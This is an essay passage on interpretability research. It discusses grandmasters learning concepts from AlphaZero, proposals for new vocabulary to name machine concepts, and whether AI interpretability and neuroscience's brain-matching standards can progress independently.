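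The grandmasters first solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but each solved only about a dozen puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain was roughly one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, easier puzzles in the last stage, or getting used to AlphaZero's general style. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would show how much the particular concepts contributed.

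The study was a demanding test of whether people can use an explanation, because the grandmasters had to predict a stronger player's choices in new positions. They learned to do this from examples alone, without brain recordings or names for the concepts. An explanation can therefore be useful even if nobody can put it into words.

Words would still make such concepts easier to discuss and pass on. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people will need new words for mach’s concepts because they differ from human ones. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to carry precise information. If researchers label an AlphaZero concept with the nearest chess term, such as "king safety", players may assume they already know what it means and miss what is new about it.

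Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary to show that such words can work. They trained only the list of numbers that represents each new word. One word let users control the length of the model's responses, and another produced more varied responses.

This shows that people can use a new word to control a model. Because length and variety are already familiar concepts, it doesn't show that a word can teach people a concept they lack. Researchers could test that by naming one of the chess concepts, showing players examples, and asking each player separately whether the word applies to new positions. If the players agreed with one another and with AlphaZero's internal activity, they would have learned what the word means.

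The chess results give some support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, because people came to understand something a network had learned. But Schut and colleagues had already discarded concepts they couldn't teach to another network, so we can infer little from the results about how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding.

### Are the two kinds of interpretability independent?

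Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko held in 2022 that neuroscientists can pursue their kind of interpretability in parallel with AI researchers and independently of them. Read as advice about research, the claim depends on three premises:

1. Researchers can succeed by one standard without succeeding by the other.
2. Progress by one standard does not regularly bring progress by the other.
3. Neither field loses much by ignoring the other's methods and results.

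There is good evidence that the two standards can be met separately, so AI researchers can produce explanations that people can use without meeting the neuroscientists' standard of matching the brain. Rotating a layer can make its units unreadable without changing its brain score under ridge regression, and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero without anyone comparing it to a brain.

It is less clear that neuroscientists can succeed without explicability. If Kaplan and Craver or Thompson are right, a model could explain the brain even if nobody understood it. If Cao and Yamins are right, experts must at least understand what the system's behavior depends on, but the network's units need not be readable and laypeople need not be able to predict its outputs.

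The evidence on shared progress is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues found no link between how readable a vision model's units were and how closely its decisions agreed with people's. Brain scores have also leveled off while networks have continued to improve at their tasks. But Hebart found that vision models with more widely shared dimensions, which tend to be easier to interpret, better predict activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. And when Merlin and Toneva trained language models to lose their match with the brain, the models also lost some linguistic information, though that may only be because any recording of a reader contains such information.

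Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the same parts of images as people, which offers a way to test the premise. This training improved the networks' match with IT, and the team says the networks produce interpretable hypotheses about what drives IT neurons. But nobody tested whether users could predict these networks better. Colin and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that they could, since relying on the same regions as people hardly correlated with readability across their six models. Researchers could train two copies of one network, using people's markings for only one, and ask users to predict the mistakes of each. If users did better with the copy that matched IT better, a single change would have improved the network by both standards.

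The view that neuroscience and AI research can ignore each other has the least support. Lepori and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, an AI tool, to find a cluster of voxels that respond to content about people. Antonello and colleagues used opaque language models to find readable explanations of brain responses, then tested those explanations in new scans. Machine-learning researchers also borrow tools from neuroscience, and *Trading places*, in The Transmitter, observes that they often reinvent similar ones when they don't. This reinvention shows that the fields can work separately but waste effort when they do.

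Kar and colleagues are mostly right if they mean that AI and neuroscience can each set their own standard of success. AI researchers don't need to show that a useful explanation matches the brain, and neuroscientists don't need to make a model of the brain understandable to laypeople. But advising the two fields to work independently is much harder to defend, because each has already made discoveries with the other's tools.
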